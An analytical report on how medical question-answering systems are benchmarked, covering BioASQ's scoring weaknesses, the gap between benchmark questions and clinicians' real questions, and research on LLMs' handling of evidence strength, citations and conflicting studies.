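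Research outside medicine supports this. *Revisiting Summarization Evaluation for Scientific Articles* (2016) attributes ROUGE's popularity to its high correlation with human scores on an early series of summarization tests. But these correlations are typically calculated across systems of very different quality, which are easy to tell apart. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) looked only at pairs of systems with close automatic scores, since scores are usually close when researchers compare a new system with the previous best. For these pairs, their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgment was near zero.

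### Synonyms and missing references

BioASQ scores exact answers by matching them against a reference, so the score depends on which names the reference includes. Das Baksi (2021), in *Recent Advances in Automated Question Answering In Biomedical Domain*, points out that exact matching ignores variant names, so a correct answer can count as wrong. For example, paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug, but if the expert listed only "paracetamol", a system that answers "acetaminophen" scores zero on a factoid question. On a list question, "acetaminophen" counts as an error and "paracetamol" counts as missing.

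BioASQ's experts list synonyms and add more in their review after the test, which can change scores a lot. Panou and colleagues report that one of their runs had a provisional factoid score (MRR) of 0.27 in batch 3 of phase B in 2025. The same run has 0.35 in the final table. The run they list as the provisional overall leader in that batch had 0.46 both times. The batch had only 20 factoid questions, so accepting one or two more answers is enough to explain the change.

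Reference articles have a similar problem, because each new question starts with only a few. *Overview of BioASQ Tasks 12b and Synergy12 in CLEF2024* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 2.18 per question for the fourth batch of 2024. Suppose nine articles answer a question and the expert has marked two. A system that finds only the other seven gets zero for average precision, while one that puts the expert's two at the top of its list gets a perfect score. Until the experts review the submissions, systems that search the way the expert did have an advantage.

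Provisional scores can lead developers to the wrong conclusion about their own methods. In 2024, Jonker and colleagues compared training a retrieval model on a few carefully labeled examples with training it on many roughly labeled ones. The larger set did better in the provisional results, but the smaller set did better in the final results, as it had in the team's internal tests. In 2025, the team also trained some models on unlabeled abstracts that resembled the labeled ones. It found no improvement in its internal tests, but noted that the method's value might only be visible in manual evaluation.

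Reference changes affect ROUGE too. In batch 1 of phase B in 2025, the best ROUGE-2 F1 fell from 0.41 in the provisional results to 0.28 in the final table, while one of the Aveiro team's runs, which condensed several answers into one, rose from 0.13 to 0.19. The systems' answers were the same, so the references must have changed, most likely because the experts had accepted some submitted answers as additional references.

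### Tuning for the wrong target

Developers use scores to decide what to build next, so a misleading score also leads to worse systems. Some also train directly on the score. Mollá and Jones trained one model to pick sentences by rewarding it with the ROUGE score of the finished summary, and trained others to predict which sentences ROUGE would score highly. Their best trained model scored 0.262 on ROUGE-SU4 F1, only slightly above the 0.252 achieved by returning the first few sentences of the snippets. The same group had already reported "surprisingly good results for the trivial approach" in *Macquarie University at BioASQ 5b* (2017).

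Among Mollá and Jones's 2018 runs, the one with the highest ROUGE recall in all five batches got the lowest expert mark in two of them but the highest in another, and the differences were mostly less than a tenth of a point. Mollá and Jones later described the experts' order as an inversion of the ROUGE order, which is somewhat too strong.

The Aveiro team tuned its 2024 systems for high ROUGE recall, but this did not bring high marks from the experts. Condensing several answers into one lowered recall, raised F1 a little and substantially improved the experts' marks. In 2025 the organizers released no automatic scores between batches, so the team chose its runs by reading the answers. Jonker and colleagues wrote that the lack of scores "inadvertently had a positive effect", because they worked on consistency instead of short-term scores.

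In the provisional ROUGE results, the condensed answers, which the team had thought were its best, ranked 26th or lower in the first three batches of phase A+. In the fourth batch, a new model that the team had trained further on BioASQ-style questions ranked first. Jonker and colleagues warned against reading much into this result before the experts had marked the answers, since the model might only have learned BioASQ's style.

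The expert marks in BioASQ's final phase A+ tables supported the team's decision to wait. The new model's run was joint 27th of 65, while a condensed run that had ranked 46th by ROUGE was joint 6th. In the three earlier batches, the team's best runs ranked second, first and first by expert marks, after provisional ROUGE ranks of 26th, 30th and 24th. In 2024, its best expert rank in phase A+ had been third. The team had also switched to stronger models, so the improvement can't be due entirely to reading the answers, but if it had followed ROUGE, it would have dropped the runs that the experts rated highest.

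Systems can also be tuned to exact-answer scores. Panou and colleagues tried every combination of 13 LLMs on old BioASQ questions. For factoid questions, where wrong guesses after the first correct one do not lower the score, pooling the answers of six models worked best. For list questions, where every wrong item lowers precision, the best combinations had about three. Panou and colleagues attribute the gain on factoid questions to the models' complementary strengths. This is plausible, but giving more guesses can also raise the score under this rule, and that does not help a doctor who wants one drug name.

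### The organizers' remedy

BioASQ's organizers avoid the weakness of ROUGE by ranking ideal answers on the experts' marks, which *Overview of BioASQ 2025* (2025) lists as the official measure. The main drawback is that expert marking is slow. The 2025 test ended in May, and Panou and colleagues, writing for the September workshop, were still waiting for the experts' marks. Teams' papers about their systems therefore often contain only provisional, automatic scores, and later readers may not know that the ranking changed. Some developers now save time by using an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers in place of a person.

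BioASQ's experts mark only the ideal (paragraph-length) answers that teams submit to the challenge, so a company that runs its product on an old test set gets no expert marks. A vendor that quotes a score for paragraph-length answers to BioASQ questions should be able to say whether experts marked them, who the experts were, and what criteria they used. If the score is ROUGE, a lead of a few points is not a good reason for a hospital to prefer the product to a rival.

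## How benchmark questions differ from questions asked in practice

Even if experts mark every answer, a benchmark score measures only how well a system answers that benchmark's questions. One BioASQ question asks which disease is most often attributed to faulty primary cilia, the hair-like structures many cells use to sense their surroundings. A cell biologist might reasonably ask this, but few family doctors will ever need the answer during an appointment.

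### A classification of doctors' questions

Ely, Osheroff and colleagues collected the 1,101 questions from Iowa family doctors for *Analysis of questions asked by family doctors regarding patient care* (1999) by having a researcher stand in the clinic hallway or the doctor's office and write down questions between patients. A letter had invited the doctors to report everything from a simple query about a drug's dose to passing doubts they would normally keep to themselves, such as not being sure what a rash is. The researchers left out questions that the patient or the medical record could answer.

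Doctors' questions can be grouped by structure, so that queries about the doses of atorvastatin and metformin both become "What is the dose of drug X?" *A taxonomy of generic clinical questions* (Ely, Osheroff and colleagues, 2000) added 295 questions from 49 primary care doctors in Oregon to an earlier collection and revised the list of question types to 64. The types fall into five areas: diagnosis, treatment, management (what to do next, without specifying a test or treatment), epidemiology and non-clinical questions. The most common type, "What is the drug of choice for condition x?", made up 11% of the 1,396 questions. Questions about the cause of a symptom and about which test to order made up 8% each.

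Sorting questions this way is only moderately reliable. Eleven people who classified the same 100 questions agreed on the exact type 55% of the time. Their kappa score, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.53 for the 64 types and 0.70 for the five broad areas, so the broad areas are more reliable for comparing two sets of questions.

### BioASQ's questions beside doctors' questions

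The table compares BioASQ questions with questions that doctors asked in the Iowa and Oregon studies. The entries are rough judgments, particularly for the BioASQ questions, because Ely and colleagues did not design their areas for laboratory science.

| Question | Source | Broad area | About one patient? | Can published sources settle it? | Fact or decision wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which disease is most often attributed to faulty primary cilia? | BioASQ | Epidemiology | No | Yes | Fact |
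| Is rheumatoid arthritis more common in men or women? | BioASQ | Epidemiology | No | Yes | Fact |
| What is the use of P85-Ab? | BioASQ | Diagnosis | No | Yes | Fact |
| What is the dose of metformin? | Clinic | Treatment | No | Yes | Fact |
| How common is depression after infectious mononucleosis? | Clinic | Epidemiology | No | Yes | Fact |
| What is this rash? | Clinic | Diagnosis | Yes | No | Fact about the patient |
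| Should an 80-year-old with known coronary disease but no symptoms have silent ischemia followed up? | Clinic | Management | Yes | In part | Decision |
| Should a woman at term whose waters have broken, but who is not in labor, come in now or wait four hours? | Clinic | Management | Yes | In part | Decision |

Some clinic questions would fit easily into BioASQ. The one about depression after mononucleosis has the same form as BioASQ's question about rheumatoid arthritis. But the usual topics differ. In Iowa, drug prescribing, obstetrics and gynecology, and adult infectious disease accounted for 36% of all questions. BioASQ's yes/no questions often concern links between genes and diseases or interactions between proteins, according to *SEMA-RAG* (2026), a paper on a medical question-answering system. The question about P85-Ab is a good example. The sample answer that Jonker and colleagues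 gave their models describes P85-Ab as a promising marker for nasopharyngeal cancer screening.

The clinic questions also depend much more on the patient. Iowa doctors asked "What is this rash?" 22 times, and 13 times they wanted to know whether an infection was viral or bacterial. No article can answer either question without a description of the patient, and even a question that looks general can depend on one detail. *Obstacles to answering doctors' questions about patient care with evidence* (Ely, Osheroff and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a doctor who asks for the dose of tetracycline for acne in a pregnant woman. Tetracycline is contraindicated in pregnancy, so the doctor needs a warning instead. A benchmark question that asked only for the dose of tetracycline for acne would not test whether a system detects the contraindication.

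Finally, doctors often want a recommendation, such as which drug or test to use, while BioASQ's factoid and list questions are answered with names. In the 1999 study, Ely and colleagues found that doctors facing a clinical problem often asked what steps to take, and that summaries of trial results and test accuracy often did not meet that need.

The Iowa doctors routinely looked up answers only to questions about drug doses. These questions have settled answers, so the clinic questions most like benchmark questions are the ones doctors already handle without much help. A system that scores well on such questions may save doctors some time, but they need more help with questions about causes and management.

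These recordings date from the 1990s and cover only primary care in two American states. The way researchers collect questions also changes the mix of question types. The Oregon researchers asked only for questions about "diagnosis or management", and their doctors asked less often about the causes of symptoms than the Iowa doctors, who had been encouraged to share vague doubts.

The mix also depends on whom the doctor is asking. In *Evaluation of the First Year(s) of Physicians Collaboration*, a study of a Dutch platform on which physicians consult one another online, 51% of 3,674 cases included a question about diagnosis. In the JAMA study, only about 14% of physicians' questions to OpenEvidence were about diagnosis. Doctors probably ask colleagues about puzzling patients and use software for questions about treatment. A benchmark for a QA system should therefore resemble the questions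 doctors would ask the software, though they might ask it more about diagnosis if they trusted its answers.

### What writing questions from abstracts leaves out

BioASQ experts can only use a question if PubMed abstracts contain enough evidence to answer it. The 2002 study by Ely and colleagues helps show how this rule would affect doctors' questions. They drew 200 questions at random from the Iowa collection and sorted them by whether research could answer them.

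| Kind of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research evidence could answer it | 106 | Which drug to choose for epididymitis |
| General, but not a matter for research evidence | 35 | The name of a rash that people with diabetes get on their legs |
| About one patient | 52 | What is causing a woman's anemia |
| Non-clinical | 7 | How to stop a patient who brings five problems to a short appointment |

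The rule would exclude the 52 questions about an individual patient, because no abstract discusses that patient, and would almost certainly exclude the seven non-clinical ones. Some of the 35 general questions could stay, since an abstract may well name the rash. So between 53% and about 70% of the doctors' questions would remain at this point.

More of the 106 questions would drop out when the expert looked for abstracts, because they were only potentially answerable. Ely and colleagues list what goes wrong when people search for answers to real questions. The trials may compare drug A with a placebo when the doctor wants to know whether it is better than drug B. They may measure cholesterol but not heart attacks, or exclude patients who have a second disease. Sometimes the studies conflict and nobody has turned them into a recommendation.

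An expert who runs into one of these problems while writing for BioASQ can drop the question or narrow it until the abstracts agree. "Is drug A better than drug B for this patient?" might become "Does drug A lower cholesterol?", which has a clear answer. The scoring also encourages this because exact answers must be short and settled. Each choice is reasonable for building a fair test, but together they remove the questions doctors are most likely to need help with.

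BioASQ's Synergy task has no such rule, and in 2025 about a third of its questions still lacked enough evidence in the last round. PubMedQA, another widely used benchmark, goes further than task b. Its questions come from the titles of research papers, so the evidence already existed when each question was created.

A high score on questions like these therefore can't show whether a system recognizes that the evidence is missing or contradictory.

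### BioASQ's defense

BioASQ's organizers have a good answer to much of this criticism. They say they aim to serve biomedical experts, and someone who studies ciliary diseases needs to know which one is most common. Such a person has time to read, wants facts from the literature and can judge a surprising answer. BioASQ also has a task, Synergy, for questions that don't yet have answers.

Part of the fault lies with people who treat benchmark scores as clinical evidence. *Question answering systems for health professionals at the point of care* (Kell, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 79 studies of such systems. Only five took their test questions from physicians in practice, and most used a panel of experts. The researchers who used panels chose BioASQ or a similar benchmark for a purpose it doesn't fit well.

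The organizers invite some of this themselves when they claim benefits for healthcare services.

### Scores change with the people who write the questions

*Overview of BioASQ 2022* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of the competing systems on an extra batch of 37 questions from eight biomedical experts who were new to the challenge. The best systems' scores "clearly decreased" compared with the other five batches. Nentidis and colleagues still considered the scores comparable, and concluded that the systems could be useful to experts who had not contributed to the training questions.

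Both points are plausible, but the batch was small. It had only six yes/no and six factoid questions, so a single factoid answer could move the score by up to 0.17. The mix was also unusual, with list questions making up 41% of this batch and 16% of the other batches. Experienced BioASQ experts reviewed the new questions before the test, which probably made them more like the usual ones. Questions straight from a clinic might lower the scores further.

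One reason to expect lower scores on questions asked in practice is that teams develop their systems on thousands of old BioASQ questions. A system can learn what the experts who write them tend to ask and how they phrase answers, and this knowledge is less useful when somebody else writes the questions.

Retrieval scores also changed sharply within the 2025 challenge. Jonker and colleagues give the preliminary scores (MAP) for finding articles:

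| Batch of 2025 | Best MAP | Median MAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The Aveiro team's best run fell from 0.43 in batch 2 to 0.18 in batch 4, although its method stayed nearly the same. Jonker and colleagues conclude that the data can shift between batches.

But most of this drop was probably temporary. According to Nentidis and colleagues, the best MAP scores for the four batches later averaged 0.58, with a spread of 0.08. If the spread is a standard deviation, no batch's final best score can have been below about 0.4. The most likely explanation is that the experts' review added more missing articles for batch 4 than for the other batches.

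The fall therefore doesn't show that batch 4 had harder questions or different writers. The drop in retrieval scores in 2026, when newcomers wrote most of the questions, is more suggestive, but those scores are preliminary too.

### One benchmark with three kinds of question

The effect of question type is easier to see when the same models answer several kinds of question. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten LLMs on Med Evidence Bench, a set of 1,536 Chinese-language items that physicians wrote at three levels.

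| Level | Items | What the model receives | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | A multiple-choice question about a guideline recommendation | 0.975–0.997 |
| Standardized scenarios | 852 | A short case with the clinical question and the facts needed to answer it | 0.292–0.658 |
| Real-world scenarios | 365 | A patient's full laboratory report, with little background and no stated problem | 0.182–0.447 |

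Physicians broke each expected answer into weighted criteria and linked every medical claim to a source passage. A model's score is the share of available points it earns. A response with a safety-critical error, such as using the wrong threshold, earns no points for that item.

All ten models answered at least 311 of the 319 guideline questions correctly, but none earned half the points on the real-world scenarios. A buyer who saw only the guideline results would think the models were equally good and nearly perfect. The scenarios resemble the clinic questions that BioASQ leaves out, because the model has to work out what is wrong before it can look for evidence.

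The models' ranking also changed. OpenEvidence came seventh on the standardized scenarios, with a score of 0.363, and first on the real-world ones, with 0.447. Qwen3.8-Max fell from third to ninth. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.19, although with ten models the true figure could be anywhere from −0.51 to 0.73.

In the real-world scenarios, models were good at picking out the relevant information (0.770 on average) and poor at naming the evidence that applied (0.165) and recommending what to do next (0.160). The evidence score was low partly because models had to name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, even though the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. A model could reach the right conclusion and still lose those points, and one that relied on an equivalent international guideline might also have received no credit.

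Other differences between the levels make it hard to say how much of the drop comes from realism. Multiple-choice questions are easier to score well on than open ones, and the guideline items named the guideline. The cases at each level covered different conditions. Zhao and colleagues did not test physicians, so it is unknown whether a good doctor would score 0.9 or 0.5 on the laboratory reports. Longer answers earned more points, about 0.058 for every extra 1,000 characters in the two models they examined, but adjusting for length didn't change the ranking on the real-world scenarios.

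An LLM judge graded the answers. On 1,296 judgments, it agreed with the majority of three physicians about as well as individual physicians agreed with one another, but all of those judgments were of one model's answers to real-world scenarios. Still, grading alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.975 and 0.447. Near-perfect recall of guidelines is poor evidence that a system can apply them to a patient.

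### What realistic questions cost

Recording questions in clinics takes a lot of time. The Iowa researchers observed for 732 hours to collect their 1,101 questions, or about 40 minutes per question. Someone must then write the answer, and in a study that Ely and colleagues cite, medical librarians needed 27 minutes on average just to search for the evidence on one question. Observing and searching together take more than an hour of skilled work per question, before a physician checks the answer.

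For *RealMedQA*, Kell, Roberts and colleagues (2024) began with recommendations from NICE, the UK body that publishes clinical guidelines. They asked six people, ranging from first-year medical students to a newly qualified doctor, to write questions that clinicians might ask and that each recommendation would answer. GPT-3.5, an LLM, did the same. Four of the six then checked 1,200 of the question-answer pairs without knowing who or what had written each question, and none checked their own. They kept only the 230 pairs (19%) in which a doctor would plausibly ask the question and the recommendation fully answered it.

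| Written by | Pairs checked | Pairs that passed | Cost per pair | Cost per pair that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 800 | 178 (22%) | $3.76 | $17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 400 | 52 (13%) | $1.21 | $9 |

Nearly all the cost of using the LLM was for checking its questions. It produced about 100,000 questions for $14, but a person had to read each one to judge its quality, at $1.21 a pair. Kell and colleagues also report a cost of $12 per good pair, but their costs and pass rates imply $9. Newer models would probably write better questions, and the higher pass rate would save money.

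The checkers often disagreed about whether a recommendation answered the question, with a kappa of 0.37 for the students' questions and 0.22 for the LLM's. A different group of checkers would have kept a somewhat different set of 230.

RealMedQA is closer to practice than BioASQ in topic, and its answers are recommendations. But its questions were not recorded from clinicians, and because each one was written from a guideline recommendation, the dataset still leaves out unanswerable questions. Some of the accepted questions are also vague. One asks what to consider when revising the management program for a child or adolescent, without naming a condition or drug. The matching recommendation is to think about reducing or stopping diazepam or baclofen, given for muscle stiffness, if they cause side effects.

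This matters for the main comparison in *RealMedQA*, where two of the better retrieval methods, one that matches words and one that matches meaning, found the right answers less often on RealMedQA than on BioASQ. Kell and colleagues attribute this to BioASQ's questions sharing more words with their source abstracts, which is probably part of the reason. But no method could reliably match the question about the child, and the BioASQ example they examined, "dna methylation in tongue is not found in the blood", is not typical of the questions BioASQ's experts write.

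Real questions are easier to collect from messages that doctors already send. The Dutch platform's 3,674 cases contained 6,691 questions, and no observer was needed to collect them. Real-POCQi is a newer set of real questions from clinicians.

### Checking a benchmark against one's own clinic

A hospital or practice can compare a benchmark's questions with its own in a few days of part-time work.

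1. Collect about 100 questions from the clinicians who would use the system. Ask them to note every question as it comes up, including vague ones and ones they don't pursue. At the Iowa rate of 3.2 questions per 10 patients, this takes about 310 patients. Messages to specialists can add more, but they will lean toward diagnosis.
2. Draw 100 questions at random from the benchmark and mix them with the clinic's.
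3. Have two people sort all 200 separately. The 64 types are too fine for this, but *What are the primary care physicians and cardiologists talking about?*, a study of telemedicine in Rio de Janeiro, used only the top two levels of the same classification, which have 26 categories. The five broad areas are enough if the two people often disagree. For each question, they should also note whether it concerns one patient, whether a published source could settle it and whether the doctor wants a fact or a decision.
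4. Compare the shares. With 100 questions in each set, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could be due to chance.
5. Ask the vendor for the system's score on only those benchmark questions that resemble the clinic's common ones. If there are fewer than 30, the score is of little use, since even 30 correct answers out of 30 are compatible with a true accuracy of 88%.
6. Put the clinic questions that have no counterpart in the benchmark to the system, and have a clinician who knows the subject read the answers. Include some questions that have no good answer, and check whether the system acknowledges this.

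## What an answer needs before a clinician can act on it

Before a clinic can test a system on its own questions, it has to decide what counts as a good answer. In 2021, Kell and colleagues argued that a correct answer is not enough, because a clinician must also be able to trust it and act on it. They proposed six criteria:

1. Reliable sources: the answer comes from guidelines and systematic reviews where these exist, and the system does not treat all studies as equal.
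2. Guidance: the answer recommends what to do in a given situation instead of only stating a fact.
3. Local fit: the answer allows for the drugs, tests, funding and resistance patterns where the clinician works.
4. Rationale: the answer includes enough of the source for the clinician to check it.
5. Conflicting evidence: the system gives priority to better evidence, and if equally good sources disagree, it presents the disagreement.
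6. Uncertainty: the system tells the clinician what is in doubt and holds back from a recommendation when the evidence is weak, absent or contradictory.

### Why "trimethoprim 200mg" is not enough

A clinician might ask which antibiotic to use for a urinary tract infection. A system that gives short factual answers might reasonably return "trimethoprim 200mg". If a BioASQ expert had written "trimethoprim" as the only reference answer, that answer would probably earn full marks, and "nitrofurantoin" would earn none. But NICE lists both drugs as first choices for women who are not pregnant, and the right prescription depends on the patient.

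| Patient with a lower UTI | What NICE recommends | Is "trimethoprim 200mg" usable? |
|---|---|---|
| Woman of 30, not pregnant, low risk of resistance | Trimethoprim 200 mg or nitrofurantoin 100 mg, either one twice a day for 3 days | Yes, once the doctor adds how often and for how long |
| Woman of 80 in a care home who took trimethoprim last month | Nitrofurantoin, if her eGFR is at least 45 | No, because the bacteria are more likely to be resistant |
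| The same woman with an eGFR of 35 | Usually pivmecillinam or fosfomycin | No |
| Pregnant woman | Nitrofurantoin for 7 days, if her eGFR is at least 45 and she is not at term | No, because trimethoprim is not among the listed options |
| Man of 50 | Trimethoprim 200 mg twice a day, or nitrofurantoin, for 7 days | Only if the doctor knows that men need the longer course |
| Child of four | Trimethoprim 50 mg twice a day for 3 days if the risk of resistance is low, or nitrofurantoin by weight | No, because it is four times the child's dose |

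Sometimes the best answer is no antibiotic yet. For women with a lower UTI who are not pregnant, NICE suggests considering a back-up prescription, which the patient uses only if she gets worse or does not start to improve within 48 hours. NICE's *UTI (lower)* (2019), a short summary of the guideline, explains that "offer" signals more certainty of benefit and "consider" signals less. An answer that gives only a drug name and a dose omits both the option to wait and the strength of the recommendation.

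The right answer also depends on location. Notts APC's *Lower UTI*, a local guideline for Nottinghamshire in England, makes nitrofurantoin the first choice. Trimethoprim is the second choice, and only for people under 65 with no risk factors for resistance. A doctor in Nottingham who followed the national table could therefore prescribe trimethoprim when the local guideline recommends nitrofurantoin.

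Resistance also changes over time. The UK Health Security Agency's data page *Antimicrobial resistance in Escherichia coli (E. coli) bacteriuria* breaks down resistance in urine samples by region and by local health board. The agency last updated it on November 27, 2026, so an LLM that answers from its training data won't have the current figures. A system that searches only PubMed abstracts would miss them too.

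### How BioASQ and other datasets rated

Kell and colleagues checked five datasets and four question-answering systems against the criteria. None of the nine met the criteria for local fit, conflicting evidence or uncertainty. The table shows their ratings on the other three criteria.

| Dataset or system | Reliable sources | Guidance | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | No | No | Yes |
| PubMedQA | No | No | Yes |
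| MEDIQA-QA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LiveQA-Medical | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MEDIQA-AnS | Yes | Yes | No |
| MEANS (system) | No | No | Yes |
| AskHERMES (system) | Yes | No | Yes |
| CLINIQA (system) | No | Yes | Yes |
| MedQA system | No | Yes | Yes |

(For MEDIQA-AnS, the text of the paper contradicts its own table and credits the dataset only with a rationale.)

The two datasets that met the most criteria, MEDIQA-QA and LiveQA-Medical, contain questions from patients and answers from MedlinePlus, a US government health website for the public.

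BioASQ met the rationale criterion because the example answer quoted its source word for word. It failed the sources criterion because that answer came from a general review article, and the guidance criterion because the answer was an absolute statement. The dataset contains no information about the clinician's resources, and Kell and colleagues write that conflicting papers were removed when it was prepared.

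These ratings are rough yes-or-no judgments, illustrated with one example answer for each dataset or system, and another BioASQ question might well have led to a guideline. A verbatim extract is also a low bar for a rationale, since it shows where the words came from but not why the system chose that source. The failures on conflict and uncertainty are harder to dispute, because they follow from BioASQ's rule that every question must be answerable from abstracts. Even in Synergy, the experts rather than the systems decide when there is enough evidence to answer.

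### The case for the criteria

The six criteria are based mostly on argument. Kell and colleagues write that the criteria need empirical testing, ideally through research in real clinical practice. The 2024 review of 79 studies later used them to rate systems. Those ratings can show how many systems meet the criteria, but not whether meeting them helps clinicians.

In a 2003 study cited by Kell and colleagues, users preferred paragraph-sized answers to short phrases. Seto, Foisy and colleagues (2012), in *The evaluation of an evidence-based clinical answer format for pediatricians*, showed 83 pediatricians a one-page summary of the evidence on a clinical question. Most found it useful, but 22 wanted more detail on the limitations and seven wanted less. Four asked for a closing recommendation from the writers, and the researchers added a section on implications for practice.

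These replies support the criteria on guidance and uncertainty, but give less support to showing doctors formal grades of evidence. Only 65% of the pediatricians knew the GRADE framework, and 33 of these 54 thought adding its ratings would greatly improve the summary. The researchers left the ratings out.

The survey is limited because its respondents were not chosen at random, many invitations went through evidence-based medicine networks, and the pediatricians gave opinions on a sample page instead of using it with patients. Still, a system probably needs information on how strong the evidence is, even if it describes that strength to the doctor in plain words.

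### Can a model tell strong evidence from weak?

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) reports a test of GPT-5, one of the leading models at the time. GPT-4o, another LLM, wrote the questions from 8,533 abstracts of systematic reviews published by Cochrane. The answer to each question was yes, no or not enough evidence. GPT-4o also recorded the quality of the evidence as high, moderate, low, very low or missing. Without seeing the reviews, GPT-5 got 67.8% of the answers right but only 38.8% of the evidence grades.

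The first figure is less impressive than it looks because a system that always answered "yes" would have scored 61% (5,167 of 8,530 questions). GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, scored 60.3%.

The second figure partly reflects a harsh test, because GPT-5 had to grade evidence it could not see, which few doctors could do either. The reference grades came from GPT-4o. When the researchers checked 100 question-answer pairs by hand, they found 86 fully consistent with the abstract and another six partly correct. Some of GPT-5's apparent errors are therefore errors in the reference grades.

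GPT-5 did much better when it was given the right source. On a sample of 500 questions it had got wrong, it answered 79% correctly with the abstract of the matching review, but only 23% with the three most relevant other abstracts from PubMed. Wang and Chen estimate from this that its overall accuracy would be 93.2% with the right review and 75.2% with PubMed search. Both estimates are probably too high because they assume that the extra abstracts would never turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

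Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested whether models' internal computations contain information about the strength of evidence that is missing from their answers. He asked 22 open-weight (downloadable) models to grade the evidence behind single-sentence medical claims on four levels. He also trained a simple classifier to predict the grade from the numbers each model computes internally while reading the claim. The median model's stated grades were right 22% of the time, and the classifier was right 47% of the time.

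The signal in the models' internal numbers seems to reflect mostly how people phrase weak and strong claims. In the paper's controls, a classifier that used only the words in each claim did better than the one that used those numbers, and classifiers trained on some grading frameworks did no better than chance on another. These results make it unlikely that the models encode the strength of the evidence but fail to report it.

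The 25% expected from random guessing is also too low a baseline. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 had the grade "low", so answering "low" every time would have been right 49% of the time, more often than the classifier. Moreover, 96% of the graded claims came from a database of trials in which the grade reflected how a trial's risk of bias compared with that of the others, which no reader could work out from one sentence. The study gives good reason to distrust a grade that a model attaches to an isolated claim, at least for models of this kind, but it does not show how well a model would grade a paper it had read.

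Tests in which models read the trials are more encouraging. Most assess risk of bias, the part of a GRADE rating that covers flaws in a trial's design. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, the models' overall judgments matched Cochrane's in 57.5% or 70% of cases, depending on which effect of the treatment was assessed. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* found that overall agreement between the model and human reviewers was well above that between some pairs of humans, but below the best pairs' rate of about 80%.

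People who developed GRADE are cautious about automating it. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes an official tool that applies explicit decision rules under human oversight. Its developers are still evaluating it. Guyatt (2026), one of GRADE's originators, wrote that no AI tool for rating evidence was yet user-friendly, trustworthy or affordable enough for widespread use. A vendor whose product shows evidence grades should be able to say how often they match those of experienced reviewers.

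### Do the cited papers support the answer?

Kell and colleagues recommended quoting sources directly where possible. LLMs usually paraphrase instead, so someone has to check the citations.

TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, tested this in its 2025 BioGen track. Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, report that 15 teams submitted 87 runs for two tasks. In one task, systems answered 30 questions in up to 250 words, with up to three PubMed citations per sentence. Experts then decided whether each cited abstract supported or contradicted its sentence, or did neither. The main measures of the citations were:

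- citation coverage: the share of sentences with at least one citation that supports them
- citation support rate: the share of all citations that support their sentence
- citation contradict rate: the share of all citations that contradict their sentence

Suppose an answer has five sentences and ten citations, seven of which support their sentences. If those seven all belong to three of the sentences, the support rate is 70% but coverage is 60%, and the doctor has no supporting citation for the other two sentences. A system can also raise its support rate by citing only its safest statements, so the two figures should be reported together.

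The experts finished assessing 17 runs, and in nine of them they judged that every answer at least partly answered the question. Across those nine runs, the support rate ranged from 57% to 92% and coverage from 53% to 88%, so an answer that experts accept may still have citations that don't support it.

In the other task, systems received 194 sentences from earlier answers and had to find further abstracts that supported or contradicted each one. The best runs reached 68% precision for supporting abstracts, counting those that experts labeled "partially supporting". For contradicting abstracts, the best precision was 8% and the best recall was 10%, both from the organizers' baseline. Experts had already checked the answers these sentences came from, so there may have been few contradictions to find. Still, these results give no evidence that a system would warn a doctor about a paper that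 disagrees with its answer.

Human checking is expensive, so the organizers also had an LLM judge, Llama 3.3, assess the citations. Gupta and colleagues' tables show that the judge was much more lenient than the experts. Averaged over the 17 runs, the support rate was 89% according to the judge and 63% according to the experts. The judge gave every run a higher rate than the experts did, and for one run the figures were 94% and 52%. Gupta and colleagues describe the automatic and expert results as similar, but leave a detailed comparison for later. The judge put the same four runs at the bottom as the experts, so it may be good enough to identify a bad system, but a support rate from an LLM judge is not comparable to one from experts.

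The questions in BioGen came from members of the public who had written to the US National Library of Medicine. Finding sources for answers to clinicians' questions may be harder or easier. A high support rate also doesn't mean the sources are reliable.

### Conflicting and missing evidence

Kell and colleagues use spinal manipulation for headaches as an example of conflicting sources. One 2011 source favored it, and two others from the same year found the evidence inconclusive. Kell and colleagues want the system to show the doctor the disagreement, ideally with the most rigorous review first.

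In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested eight LLMs on 3,602 questions, each with two to four PubMed abstracts. They sorted the questions by whether the abstracts agree, seem to conflict but differ because of study conditions, truly conflict, or do not answer the question. For each true conflict, two reviewers had agreed on which conclusion had better support.

The models did well except on true conflicts, where their main conclusion matched the reviewers' choice in only 4% to 34% of cases, even with a prompt stating that the evidence conflicted and that they should commit to one conclusion. In 69% of the failures, the model did not commit to a conclusion.

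Whether an answer should choose between conflicting studies depends on the question. One question asked about a gene variant, MTHFR 677TT, and the risk of colorectal cancer. One model listed the opposing studies, while another concluded that the variant lowers the risk, because one of the abstracts was a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies. The second answer is better, and Kell and colleagues would presumably agree, since they want systems to put stronger evidence first. Another question asked about two hormones, ANP and renin. The reference answer was that ANP inhibits renin, but two of the four abstracts reported that it stimulates renin in rats, so a careful reader could reasonably decline to choose.

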